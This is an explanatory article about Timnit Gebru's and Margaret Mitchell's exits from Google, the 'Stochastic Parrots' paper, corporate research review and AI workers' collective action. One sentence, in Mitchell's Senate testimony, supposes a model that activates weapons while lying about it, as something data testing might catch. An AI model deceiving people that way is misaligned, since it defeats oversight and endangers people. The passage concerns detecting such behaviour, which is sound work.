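# AI ethics scholars on speaking out: from the Google exits of 2020 and 2021 to the OpenAI departures of 2024

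## The Ethical AI team and the paper on large language models

Computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell together led Ethical AI, a Google research team that studied the harm AI can do to people. Gebru left in December 2020 (Google says she resigned, she says Google fired her), and Google fired Mitchell the following February. The dispute began with a research paper on large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The case became a standard example in arguments about whether an AI company's employees can criticise its technology. AI ethics scholars went back to it in 2024, when several safety researchers left OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

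AI ethics and AI safety are different research communities. Ethics scholars study the harms AI does to people now, such as bias, surveillance, exploited labour and environmental damage. Safety researchers work mainly on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Gebru sided with the ethics scholars early. Simonite (2021) reports in the Wired article *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Gebru counted six Black people among 8,500 attendees at the field's main conference in 2016. Afterwards, Gebru wrote on Facebook that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world" but about the groupthink and arrogance of the people building them.

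In *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitchell (2024) grants that people disagree about whether present harms or existential risk should come first, but she thinks the remedies are largely the same. She argues that because a model tends to do the kinds of things its training data contain, developers should run controlled tests of which data produce which behaviour, and repeat them as they make the model bigger. She thinks this would give warning both of a model that discriminates and of one that activates weapons while lying about it. This would work only if dangerous behaviour left traces in the data beforehand, and she admits that researchers dispute whether it always does.

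### The team

Mitchell joined Google in 2016 from Microsoft, where she had worked on software that describes images to blind people. In 2015 she showed one of her systems photographs of an oil depot explosion that had wounded dozens. The system generated a comment about how great the scene was, because it had been trained on mostly cheerful captions. In late 2017 she formed a small team at Google and named it Ethical AI.

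Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018. She was already well known for a study with Joy Buolamwini of MIT, published that February, which tested commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The services were nearly perfect on white men but misclassified darker-skinned women up to 35% of the time, a figure reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020). Microsoft, her employer at the time, was among the companies whose products she tested.

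The team's best-known product is the model card, which Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators introduced in January 2019. It is a short document that accompanies an AI model, states what the model is for, and compares how well it performs for different groups, such as people of different races, genders or ages. Mitchell says Google promoted people for launching things, so she turned careful practice into something a team could launch. Google's cloud division adopted the cards.

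According to Simonite, the team had about a dozen members, including sociologists and anthropologists, and it had some influence. It got Gmail's suggested replies to stop defaulting to "he" for engineers. It also helped persuade Google to sell only a narrow face recognition service, which identified public figures for vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold broader ones. But product teams often had no engineers to spare for this work, and Mitchell sometimes wrote the code herself. In September 2020 she and Gebru learned that their team had not been invited to a meeting where 40 Google employees discussed the future of large language models.

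### What the paper argued

That same month Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of these models. Bender had not, and they decided to write a paper together. Bender brought in a graduate student, Angelina McMillan-Major, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three more Google colleagues. Bender (2022) names the three as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides of a later talk. The published version carries only four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell.

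In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) survey other researchers' findings, without new experiments, and ask whether developers should keep making language models bigger. They describe growth from Google's BERT in 2019, with 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) and 16 gigabytes of training text, to Google's Switch-C in early 2021, with 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes.

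Bender and colleagues' first concern is energy. They cite Emma Strubell and her co-workers, who estimated in 2019 that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That procedure was not an ordinary training run, because it included a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out many model designs. Strubell's team estimated that training the basic version of BERT once took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. Bender and colleagues care most about who is harmed. They ask whether it is fair that people in the Maldives or in flooded parts of Sudan should suffer the climate effects of ever larger English models when nobody is building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

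The second argument is that even a huge amount of web text doesn't represent humanity. OpenAI collected the training text for GPT-2 by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 Pew Research Center survey found that 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. These figures describe the people who picked the links rather than those who wrote the pages, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. Surveys have found that women and girls make up between 8.8% and 15% of Wikipedia's contributors. Filtering can make the text even less representative. The makers of another training set removed every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them related to sex, and Bender and colleagues point out that this also removes some of what LGBTQ people write for one another. A model trained once on old text also keeps old usage after social movements have changed how people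 talk.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" then turns to what it calls documentation debt, which developers build up when they collect so much text that nobody can later work out what is in it. Without a record of the data, people harmed by a model have little evidence to cite. The paper recommends setting aside a budget for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as that budget can cover.

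"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is best known for arguing that a language model has no access to what words are about, because it learns only from the form of text, by predicting which words come next. As evidence, the paper cites studies in which researchers removed accidental cues from language tests and found that the models had been relying on them. Readers take fluent sentences to be what somebody meant, because people interpret all language by imagining a speaker who intends something. The stochastic parrot of the title is a system that strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning".

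The practical danger in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is that people will trust or act on text for which nobody is accountable. The paper's example is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The example is imperfect, as the paper half concedes, because its main worry is long, fluent passages that hide an error, and this was a single short phrase. The paper also concedes that larger models had somewhat improved speech recognition, and with it automatic captions for deaf people, though it doubts that size is the only way to achieve this.

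### How the paper passed review, and what came after

Google researchers need approval before they publish anything. They submit each paper internally, and colleagues check it for problems such as trade secrets. In June 2020, Google began also requiring researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up any of dozens of sensitive topics, including bias in Google's own services, according to *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report reprinted in Insurance Journal. Reuters found at least three cases that year in which the company had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. In one, a senior manager told researchers studying recommendation software to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and they then deleted every reference to Google products. Reuters could not establish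 whether the parrots paper went through the extra review.

The paper went through Google's ordinary approval process. Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits* reports that Gebru filed it on October 7, 2020, and had approval a day later. By her account, her manager, Samy Bengio, approved it. She and her co-authors then submitted it to an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The paper probably surprised few people at Google. In an email that Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints in full, Gebru wrote that she had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers and had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before the writing began. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, also knew of it and had told her he "would definitely learn from reading it".

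In late November Megan Kacholia, a vice president who ranked above Bengio, called Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. Kacholia told her to retract the paper or take the Google authors' names off it, and set a deadline of November 27, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru asked who had objected and to what. Kacholia gave Bengio a document listing the faults and told him to read it to Gebru but not hand it over. Google later said managers feared she would spread it around the company. According to Gebru's notes, which Simonite draws on, the document proposed no specific edits. It criticized the paper for treating some subjects "casually" and painting too bleak a picture, and it claimed that Google had engineered all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. Gebru sent back a six-page response and asked how she might revise the paper. The following Monday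 Kacholia wrote to ask for confirmation that the paper would be retracted or the Google names removed, and the exchange that followed ended in Gebru's exit.

Dean gave staff a different account of the review in an email that Platformer also prints. He wrote that Google requires two weeks for such a review, and that the authors had allowed one day and then submitted the paper without waiting for feedback. The dates support his claim about the single day. But Google Walkout for Real Change, an employee group that supported Gebru, published internal figures showing that most approvals came right before the deadline and 41% came after it. If those figures are right, Google had a two-week rule but seldom enforced it.

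### Dean's scientific objection

Dean's main complaint was that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". He wrote that it discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later work showing much greater efficiency, and that it raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it.

The efficiency charge, put that strongly, doesn't fit the text. Bender gave a reporter an early draft, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* describes 128 references, some of them to work on making language models smaller and cheaper to run. The authors knew of this work and argued that it was not enough. In the published version, they discuss several methods for shrinking a model, then note that the smaller models still need a great deal of data and processing. Dean had more of a point on bias. The draft cited research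 on measuring bias, which is not the same as research on removing it, and the published paper also has much more on detecting bias and curating data than on correcting a trained model.

Bender replied that she was "very open" to adding references and that the conference would review the paper anyway. The conference's reviewers accepted it. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. Reviewers commonly complain about missing citations, and the usual remedy is to add them. It's hard to see how missing citations would justify withdrawing a paper, or how removing the Google employees' names would have fixed the problem.

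The paper's criticisms were not new. Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*, notes that OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had a substantial section on some of the same problems of bias and energy. He also notes that Google had money at stake, because BERT helped to run its search engine and worked best on chips that it rented out. In *Stochastic parrots*, a post on Language Log, a linguist found the paper Gebru co-wrote so "bland and uncontroversial" that he could not see what Google had to fear from it, though he cautioned that Wired's account seemed to come mostly from Gebru's and Mitchell's side.

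Dean's efficiency argument got better support later. In April 2021 David Patterson, Dean and their co-authors, most of them at Google, published "Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training", which disputed the 284-tonne estimate. Strubell's group, working from outside Google, had assumed that the company's original architecture search used ordinary hardware and full-sized models throughout. Google had used small stand-in models on its own more efficient machines. Patterson's team put the true emissions about 88 times lower, at a little over 3 tonnes. This was a serious correction to the most striking number in the energy section, but it came out five months after Kacholia's ultimatum and relied on details of Google's operations that outsiders could not easily have known. If managers had wanted the number fixed, they could have told Gebru in November what was wrong with it. The question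 of who bears the environmental harm doesn't depend on that one estimate.

The paper's other claims have held up unevenly. Language models now solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which is very hard to reconcile with the suggestion that building ever larger ones was leading researchers astray, whatever one thinks about meaning. The concerns about data and energy remain relevant. Mitchell told the Senate in 2024 that developers still had no standard practice for measuring what is in their training data, and the industry's demand for electricity has grown enormously since 2020.

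## How Gebru and Mitchell left Google, and how each side told it

Gebru heard Google's demand on November 19, 2020, the day before her vacation, and cried during the call. In NPR's *Google Researcher Discusses Departure* (2020), she said that "one paper is really not the end of the world". She was upset that Google had given her an order without any discussion, after two years of having to fight for everything.

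Some of those fights were with the same managers. In November 2018, two months into the job, Gebru joined a walkout over the $90 million that Google had reportedly paid a departing executive accused of sexual harassment. She complained about "toxic men" and the lack of senior women on an internal mailing list called Brain Women and Allies, and soon had to discuss the post with Dean and someone from human resources. Later she and a colleague warned Dean that another researcher had a history of harassment accusations. The man's lawyers accused the two women of defamation, and Google's lawyers told them to hire their own lawyers. Google told Bloomberg that it had begun investigating the man as soon as it received reports, and that he left before the investigation finished.

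By Gebru's account, Google also hesitated to make her a manager. She told MIT Technology Review that Bengio had to ask her, on behalf of his superiors, whether she knew that she could "get fired for things" and that a manager has to represent Google. One colleague, speaking anonymously to Simonite, called her behavior "very far outside the norm" and said that some people avoided certain technical topics around her for fear of an argument about race or gender. Mitchell tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would help Google argue that it could police itself.

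### Gebru's two emails

On Tuesday, December 1, the day after Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had complied, Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open review process for future research. If Google refused, she would leave after taking time to make sure her team could cope. She later tweeted that she had asked to negotiate "a last date" after her vacation. Data Center Dynamics noted at the time that nobody had published this email, so outsiders had to rely on the two sides' accounts of it.

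Gebru sent the second email to the Brain Women and Allies list, and Platformer published it in full. Colleagues on the list were writing a document about the low share of women among the research organization's hires that year, about 14%. Gebru told them to stop writing such documents "because it doesn't make a difference". She argued that nobody at Google was held accountable for missing diversity targets. She wrote that, as she understood it, 39% of Bengio's hires were women and he had gained nothing by it, while people who spoke up for underrepresented groups made their own lives worse. She then described what had happened to her paper, without naming Kacholia, and called it "silencing marginalized voices". She ended by suggesting that her colleagues hold leaders accountable and seek outside pressure, for example from the Congressional Black Caucus.

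The reply came the following night, while Gebru was in Austin, Texas, on a road trip. She first heard about it from a team member, who messaged her, "You resigned??" She found an email from Kacholia in her personal inbox and tweeted part of it. According to Screenshot Media's *Leading AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru has been fired from Google. Why?*, Kacholia thanked her for making her conditions clear, said Google could not agree to the first two, and wrote, "we are accepting your resignation". Kacholia also said she would have to leave sooner than she had proposed, because parts of her email to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google had already cut off her work account. That night Gebru tweeted, "I was fired by @JeffDean for my email to Brain women and Allies."

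### Dean's email and Gebru's account

Dean gave Google's version to his staff the next morning, December 3, and later put it online. Much of it concerned the late submission of the paper and its missing citations. He and Gebru agree about more of her exit than the public argument suggested. Both say that she set conditions and said she would leave if Google didn't meet them, and that Google refused. Dean wrote that she had proposed to "work on an end date", but he didn't explain why Google never worked one out with her.

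Gebru and Dean describe her conditions differently. According to Dean, she wanted the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted and their exact feedback. He left out her offer to remove her name from the paper and her request for a better process in future. Dean had a reasonable case for keeping the names private, since academic journals usually keep reviewers anonymous, but journals do give authors the reviews. Dean wrote that Google wanted its internal checks to "rival peer-reviewed journals", and by that standard Gebru should at least have received the written criticisms, which Bengio had only been allowed to read aloud.

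The main dispute is over whether Gebru resigned. According to *Tensions in Google's ethical AI group increase as it sends demands*, a CNN report on CTV News, she clarified in later tweets that nobody at Google had explicitly told her she was fired. She still insisted that she had not resigned. Her team coined the verb "resignate" for announcing a resignation that the person never gave. Google's word, "resigned", doesn't fit the facts well, because Gebru had offered to leave later, on a date to be agreed, and Google put her out that night. But "fired" leaves out that she had told Google in writing that she was prepared to go. The label matters legally as well as for reputation. US employers can usually dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, but they can't lawfully punish them for complaining about discrimination, and a retaliation claim is harder to bring after a resignation.

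Dean and Kacholia also gave different accounts of the cause. Kacholia gave Gebru's email to the list as the reason for ending her employment early, while Dean mentioned it only after he had explained the exit, as something else he felt bad about. So Gebru was right that the email played a part, at least in the timing, though Kacholia's message doesn't show that Google would have kept her without it. Dean also told staff that Gebru had urged them to "stop work on critical DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion). That was only partly fair, because although she dismissed targets and mentoring schemes as useless, she wanted her colleagues to put their effort into something that might work better.

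Gebru became less sure of the cause as the days passed. She told NPR that her "best guess" was that Google had been looking for a reason to get rid of her, largely because she spoke up. When MIT Technology Review asked her on December 14 whether the paper was the real reason, she said she didn't know. She suspected certain vice presidents, and was surprised that Dean had signed off on her exit. Six months later, Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why her resistance had led to such a sudden exit. Some people at Google suspected a turf war with other responsible AI teams that worked more closely with the company's products.

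### The petition and Pichai's memo

Google Walkout for Real Change put up a petition within a day. By December 3, more than 400 Google employees and more than 500 academics and others in the industry had signed it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV (2020). By December 15, over 2,600 employees and 4,300 other people had signed. They called Gebru's exit retaliation and "unprecedented research censorship". The signatories wanted Google to explain why executives had blocked the paper and to set clear rules for reviewing research, according to *Timnit Gebru*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people who raise concerns about AI.

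Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to all staff on December 9. Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020) quotes him as saying that the reaction to Gebru's departure had "seeded doubts" among employees about their place at Google, and that he was sorry for that. He didn't say that Google had treated Gebru wrongly. He promised a review covering everything from "de-escalation strategies" to new procedures. CBS News' *Google CEO Says Company Will Review Abrupt Exit Of AI Scholar* points out that he called the exit neither a firing nor a resignation. Gebru replied that the memo contained "no plans for accountability".

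A week later the Ethical AI team sent Pichai a letter with its own demands, through Alex Hanna, a senior researcher. The team wanted Google to offer Gebru a higher position than her old one, remove Kacholia from the team's management chain, and promise not to punish anyone who had defended Gebru. It also wanted Dean and Kacholia to apologize. In the letter, quoted by Fortune (2020), the team argued that its research must be able to "contest the company's short-term interests". Google had never clearly agreed to that when it hired an ethics team, and the quarrel over the paper suggests that at least some of its managers didn't accept it.

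Google also lost some support elsewhere. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai questioning his commitment to preventing harm from AI. David Baker, a director who had worked at Google for 16 years, resigned over Gebru's treatment. According to Simonite, Luke Stark, a University of Western Ontario academic who studies AI's social effects, applied to Google for $60,000 that December but refused the money in protest.

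### Mitchell's suspension and dismissal

Mitchell was now running the team without her co-lead. Google had recently promoted both women to staff research scientist, a rank Mitchell had thought carried some job security. She argued publicly that racism and sexism were behind Gebru's exit, and that Google was wrong to call it a resignation. She also joined the Alphabet Workers Union, a new union at Google's parent company whose founders cited Gebru's treatment as one reason for organizing.

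Mitchell also began collecting evidence. People inside Google told Simonite that she had written a small program to search her work email for notes she had kept about incidents she considered discriminatory. A source gave Axios' *Scoop* (2021) a similar account, and said she was looking for examples of how Google had treated Gebru.

Mitchell's lockout became public on Tuesday, January 19, 2021. Google told Axios that its security systems had locked her account automatically after detecting that thousands of files had gone from it to several outside accounts. Earlier that day, Mitchell had mocked Pichai's plan to meet leaders of historically Black colleges. She tweeted that a company with a record of alienating Black women could either try to undo the damage or look for more Black people to like it, and she called the second option tokenism. Google said it had detected the file transfers the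 day before it told her about the lock. If that's right, the alert probably came before the tweet, although the timing looked suspicious.

Google kept Mitchell locked out for a month while it investigated. On Friday, February 19, she tweeted, "I'm fired." Gebru said Mitchell got the news in an email to her personal address. In a statement printed in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Google accused Mitchell of several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees".

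Google and the people who described Mitchell's search could both be telling the truth. A manager's work email is full of internal documents and information about colleagues, so someone who copied a large part of it to collect evidence of discrimination would very likely have taken both. Nobody outside Google can judge how sensitive the files were, who received them, or whether Google would have fired another manager for the same thing. Two other cases gave some reason to wonder, though neither shows what happened in Mitchell's. In late 2019, during a conflict between management and activist workers, Google fired four employees for what it called data-security violations. In December 2020, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces US labor law, accused the company of unlawfully watching and questioning workers.

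Mitchell said little about her dismissal at the time. She declined to comment to VentureBeat beyond describing herself as "confused and hurting". Her lawyers issued a press release saying that Google had fired her after she had been "raising concerns of race and gender equity at Google". The release gave her view of the motive, but in far less detail than Gebru had given reporters within two weeks of her own exit.

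### What Google announced

On February 18, before it dismissed Mitchell, Google put its responsible AI teams, including Ethical AI, under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering who would report to Dean (Grant and Bass, 2021). Croak, who is Black, was a distinguished engineer known for her work on internet telephony. She had not done research on AI ethics, but the previous autumn she had told Gebru that the language-model paper sounded interesting and had asked for a copy. Members of the Ethical AI team said the company's moves kept surprising them.

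The next day, hours before Mitchell's tweet, Google told employees that it had finished reviewing Gebru's exit, but it did not release the findings. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reports that the company would tie pay for executives at vice president level and above partly to diversity goals, and would streamline its process for publishing research. Human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures, and KTVZ adds that Google would more than double its employee retention staff. Dean apologized, writing that he and his colleagues "should have handled this situation with more sensitivity".

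The pay rule was a real concession, because Gebru had complained in her email to the list that leaders faced no consequences for failing on diversity. In The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* (2021), she says that Google was now adopting some of the "things I presumably got fired asking for", without holding anyone responsible. Google was free to drop such goals, and in February 2025 it scrapped its diversity hiring targets. Fortune (2025) reports that Google also removed a sentence about its commitment to diversity from its annual report. The company said that, as a federal contractor, it was responding to recent court decisions and executive orders.

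The change to research review may have made things worse for critical researchers. Dean promised them firmer guidance on the company's "research goals and priorities". A Google source later told Simonite that this meant lawyers, product teams and other specialists would have more input on papers about sensitive or commercial topics. Gebru had asked who was judging a paper and why, and adding reviewers would not tell her successors either of those things. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, had already complained in a long internal email about changes that company lawyers made to a different paper on language models. He said the lawyers had played down the problems it reported and removed references to Google's own technology, which he compared to "Big Brother stepping in".

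### What speaking out cost them

Gebru went public within hours, though her first tweets gave few details and she couldn't share her email to the list because she had lost access to it. The next day she gave Bloomberg an interview about the paper, the ultimatum and her conditions. By mid-December she was naming executives and describing specific meetings. Her openness let others check parts of her story, and some of the documents supported it. It also exposed her to attack. According to AIWI, anonymous accounts harassed her online, and a small group of academics with no ties to her or Google dismissed her work as "advocacy" and "identity politics".

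Gebru had already lost her job and the team she had spent two years building. She told MIT Technology Review that she worried more about the people still at Google who were taking risks for her. She had other job offers but told Simonite that she couldn't imagine returning to the industry soon. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from charitable foundations. Few people who lose their jobs this way could raise that much, and Gebru had been well known before she joined Google.

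Mitchell also lost her job, after a month of not knowing whether she still had one. She had spoken openly about Gebru's treatment while still employed, when doing so was arguably riskier. Once Google accused her of taking confidential files, she had good reason to let lawyers speak for her, whether or not the accusation was true.

No public source settles whether either woman signed an exit agreement, a contract in which a departing employee may promise to keep information secret or not to criticize the company, often for money. AIWI mentions none in its account of Gebru's case. Gebru told much of her story before there was time to negotiate an agreement and kept criticizing Google afterward, so she is unlikely to have accepted a general ban on criticism. Mitchell's lawyers also criticized the company publicly after her dismissal. Either woman could still have agreed to something narrower,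 such as keeping the terms of a settlement private.

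## What the ethics scholars argued about worker voice and secrecy

Between 2021 and 2023, Gebru, Mitchell and their supporters used the Google dispute to raise the broader question of who controls AI research. They argued that company review distorts what the public reads. They also thought employees could do little about it without collective power, better laws and research funding from outside the industry.

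### Company review and the research record

In December 2020, while she still worked at Google, Mitchell told Reuters (in a report reprinted by Insurance Journal) that if researchers couldn't publish for reasons unrelated to good peer review, "we're getting into a serious problem of censorship".

Suppose a company's researchers write 100 papers in a year, and 30 of them criticize its technology. Reviewers block half of the critical papers and none of the others. Outsiders then see 85 papers, of which 15 are critical, so the critical share is 18% instead of 30%. All 85 may be accurate, so checking them one at a time won't reveal that others are missing. To correct for the missing papers, readers would need to know how many the reviewers had blocked, and companies don't usually publish that. If reviewers also persuade researchers to tone down five of the 15 until nobody would call them critical,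 the share drops to 12%.

Reuters mostly found papers that had been toned down. The researchers whom a manager had told to be positive worried in their draft that recommendation software could spread disinformation and increase political polarization. In the published version they wrote instead that it can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". Another team found that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training data, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, they published the finding but removed a discussion of how it might break copyright or European privacy law. That case is less clear-cut, because any company's lawyers would hesitate to let employees write that its products may be illegal.

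The ethics scholars objected to reviewers choosing papers based on what the papers concluded. Employers can fairly check the quality of research they pay for and protect trade secrets, but a real quality check wouldn't change the balance in the example. If reviewers rejected half of the 100 papers for poor work, whatever the papers concluded, 15 of the remaining 50 would be critical, which is still 30%.

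They also doubted that Google's review did much to check quality. Dean had told staff that it drew on a wide range of social scientists, ethicists and other specialists. Alex Hanna, a sociologist on the Ethical AI team, called this "patently false" in one of the two resignation letters that make up Hanna and Baker (2022), *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales*. Hanna was one of a handful of social scientists on staff, so she was well placed to know how few there were, but less well placed to know who had read any particular paper. Dean also pointed out that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year. That shows Google didn't suppress the subject, but not how many critical papers never came out.

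More recent reports suggest that the rules have tightened. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times investigation of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab. Seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect Google's competitive edge. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, managers held some papers back for up to six months and blocked others. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the lab held back work in which Google's own models did worse. This is much closer to what Mitchell complained about than delaying a paper because a rival could copy its methods, which is ordinary protection of trade secrets. The lab reportedly also held back research on weaknesses in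 OpenAI's models, so it wasn't only protecting its own reputation, but readers lost critical findings in both cases.

OpenAI faced a similar accusation in 2025. Citing a Wired investigation, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that the company had become "more guarded" about negative findings from its economists, such as how many jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly quit over this. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote to colleagues that the team was more or less working as OpenAI's advocacy arm. According to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025), OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope.

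OpenAI's chief economist reported to its head of global affairs, the executive in charge of political relations. Google has since made a similar arrangement and is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Both arrangements put researchers who may find bad news under people whose job is to defend the company in public. Those people have an obvious reason to prefer good news, though neither arrangement proves that anyone has altered a finding.

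### Lone ethicists and collective power

The Alphabet Workers Union went public in January 2021. In a New York Times essay, reprinted in San Jose Inside's *Google Employees* (2021), its leaders promised to make sure that workers "know what they're working on" and can do their jobs without fear of retaliation. When Google locked Mitchell's account that month, the union defended her in its *AWU statement on retaliation against Margaret Mitchell* (2021), calling her suspension and Gebru's exit "an attack on the people" trying to make Google's technology more ethical. But as a minority union, it couldn't legally force Google to bargain, and Google dismissed Mitchell a month later.

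Hanna resigned on February 2, 2022, to become director of research at Gebru's new institute. "I am quitting because I'm tired," she wrote. She described senior managers yelling at her and her colleagues when they pointed out that products were harming a marginalized group. She wrote that Google's research division had never recruited a Black woman as a research scientist before Gebru. She thought these problems came from how the company recruited, promoted and made money, so removing a few bad managers wouldn't solve them.

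Hanna advised people still in the industry to keep complaining and to listen to one another's complaints. Drawing on the scholar Sara Ahmed, she argued that people who file a complaint learn which rules a company applies strictly to some employees and loosely to others. When they share what they have learned, they can see a pattern that none of them could have proved alone. Dylan Baker, an engineer who left the team the same month, wrote that Google's leaders had no reason to let employees influence the company's direction if that got in the way of growth. Baker had found solidarity "indispensable in effecting change".

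Two studies from 2023 tested these claims on people outside Gebru's circle. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. One of the four authors worked at Google Research. They contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. The study may therefore have missed some of the people who had the most information to share.

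Ali and colleagues found that engineers and product managers were usually friendly to ethics workers, but that the ethics workers had no authority to make them change anything. Product managers controlled the time and money and had launch dates to meet. Companies judged staff by figures such as revenue and user numbers, and harm that hadn't happened yet was very hard to quantify. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on. One intern had three bosses in three months. Google's Ethical AI team had also complained about reorganizations in its December 2020 letter to the company's leaders, saying that they sometimes moved activists into new roles.

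Dave, a pseudonymous interviewee in Ali and colleagues' study, had started the ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to be the one blowing the whistle when something went wrong, and "there were really no protections in place for me". Several interviewees brought up Gebru unprompted as proof of the risk, especially for people from marginalized groups. Ali and colleagues concluded that companies were leaving individuals with a burden that belonged to the organization, and they warned against relying on such people instead of collective action and structural reform.

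For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers in 2022 whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and what they did about it. They got 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Military uses came up most often, followed by privacy, advertising and surveillance. The engineers had volunteered because they had such concerns, so the study can't show how common the concerns are. A later survey of 421 developers gives some idea. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026).

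Widder and colleagues found that the outcome of raising a concern depended heavily on how much the engineer was questioning. One man noticed a data error in a safety simulation for construction cranes, and his company investigated it enthusiastically. When he later objected that a rounding rule would wrongly deny some people insurance and suggested a fix, the client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Engineers who objected to their company's basic purpose saw almost no option except leaving, and those with dependents or temporary work visas often couldn't risk leaving. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers need help building collective power more than help spotting problems. Hardly any participants brought up unions themselves, though, so this remedy came mostly from the researchers.

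Some people think ethicists achieve more by staying and working quietly, and both studies contain evidence for this. One of Ali's interviewees almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. A researcher in Widder's study steered his team from software that identifies faces in photographs to software that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. Mitchell and Gebru's team had also changed some Google products. Leaving can also accomplish nothing. One engineer regretted turning down a contract he found unethical, because the company hired someone else.

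But most of these successes also suited the company. The researcher who changed the face software did it by telling his managers that they had too few staff for the harder project. Insiders' influence also depends on the company wanting to keep them. Widder's *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) cites Microsoft, which laid off one of its ethics teams and defended the decision by saying it had moved individual ethicists into product teams. That defense had some merit, since Ali's interviewees did best when product teams consulted them early, but an ethicist inside a product team is also under more pressure to let the product launch. By March 2022, Gebru had lost patience with working from the inside. In Fortune's *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022), she recalled spending much of her time at Google trying to change other people's behavior, such as by emailing colleagues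 who had organized a workshop with some 15 men and no women. She now preferred to support people who already agreed with her.

Both approaches have had a hard test at Google this year. In April 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, spent months arguing internally, tried to recruit Dean as an ally, and resigned in June after these efforts failed. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. In May, DeepMind staff in London began what Nolan calls the first formal attempt to unionize a leading AI lab. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily but offered talks through a conciliation service.

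Collective pressure hasn't reversed the Pentagon deal either, but it has a better record at Google than individual persuasion. In 2018, after employees revolted over another military contract, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. That was a bigger concession than any Ali's interviewees described, but Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. Employees had no way to enforce it, which is a good argument for a union that can negotiate binding agreements.

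### What the law protects

On March 8, 2021, the employee group Google Walkout for Real Change published an open letter in support of the Ethical AI team. Schweller (2021), in *Google Employees Demand Stronger Whistleblower Protections for AI Researchers*, quotes the group as calling existing whistleblower law "wholly insufficient" at companies developing technology. The group wanted state and national lawmakers to protect workers who "call out harmful technology when they see it". Days before her exit, Gebru had asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on such a law for AI ethics.

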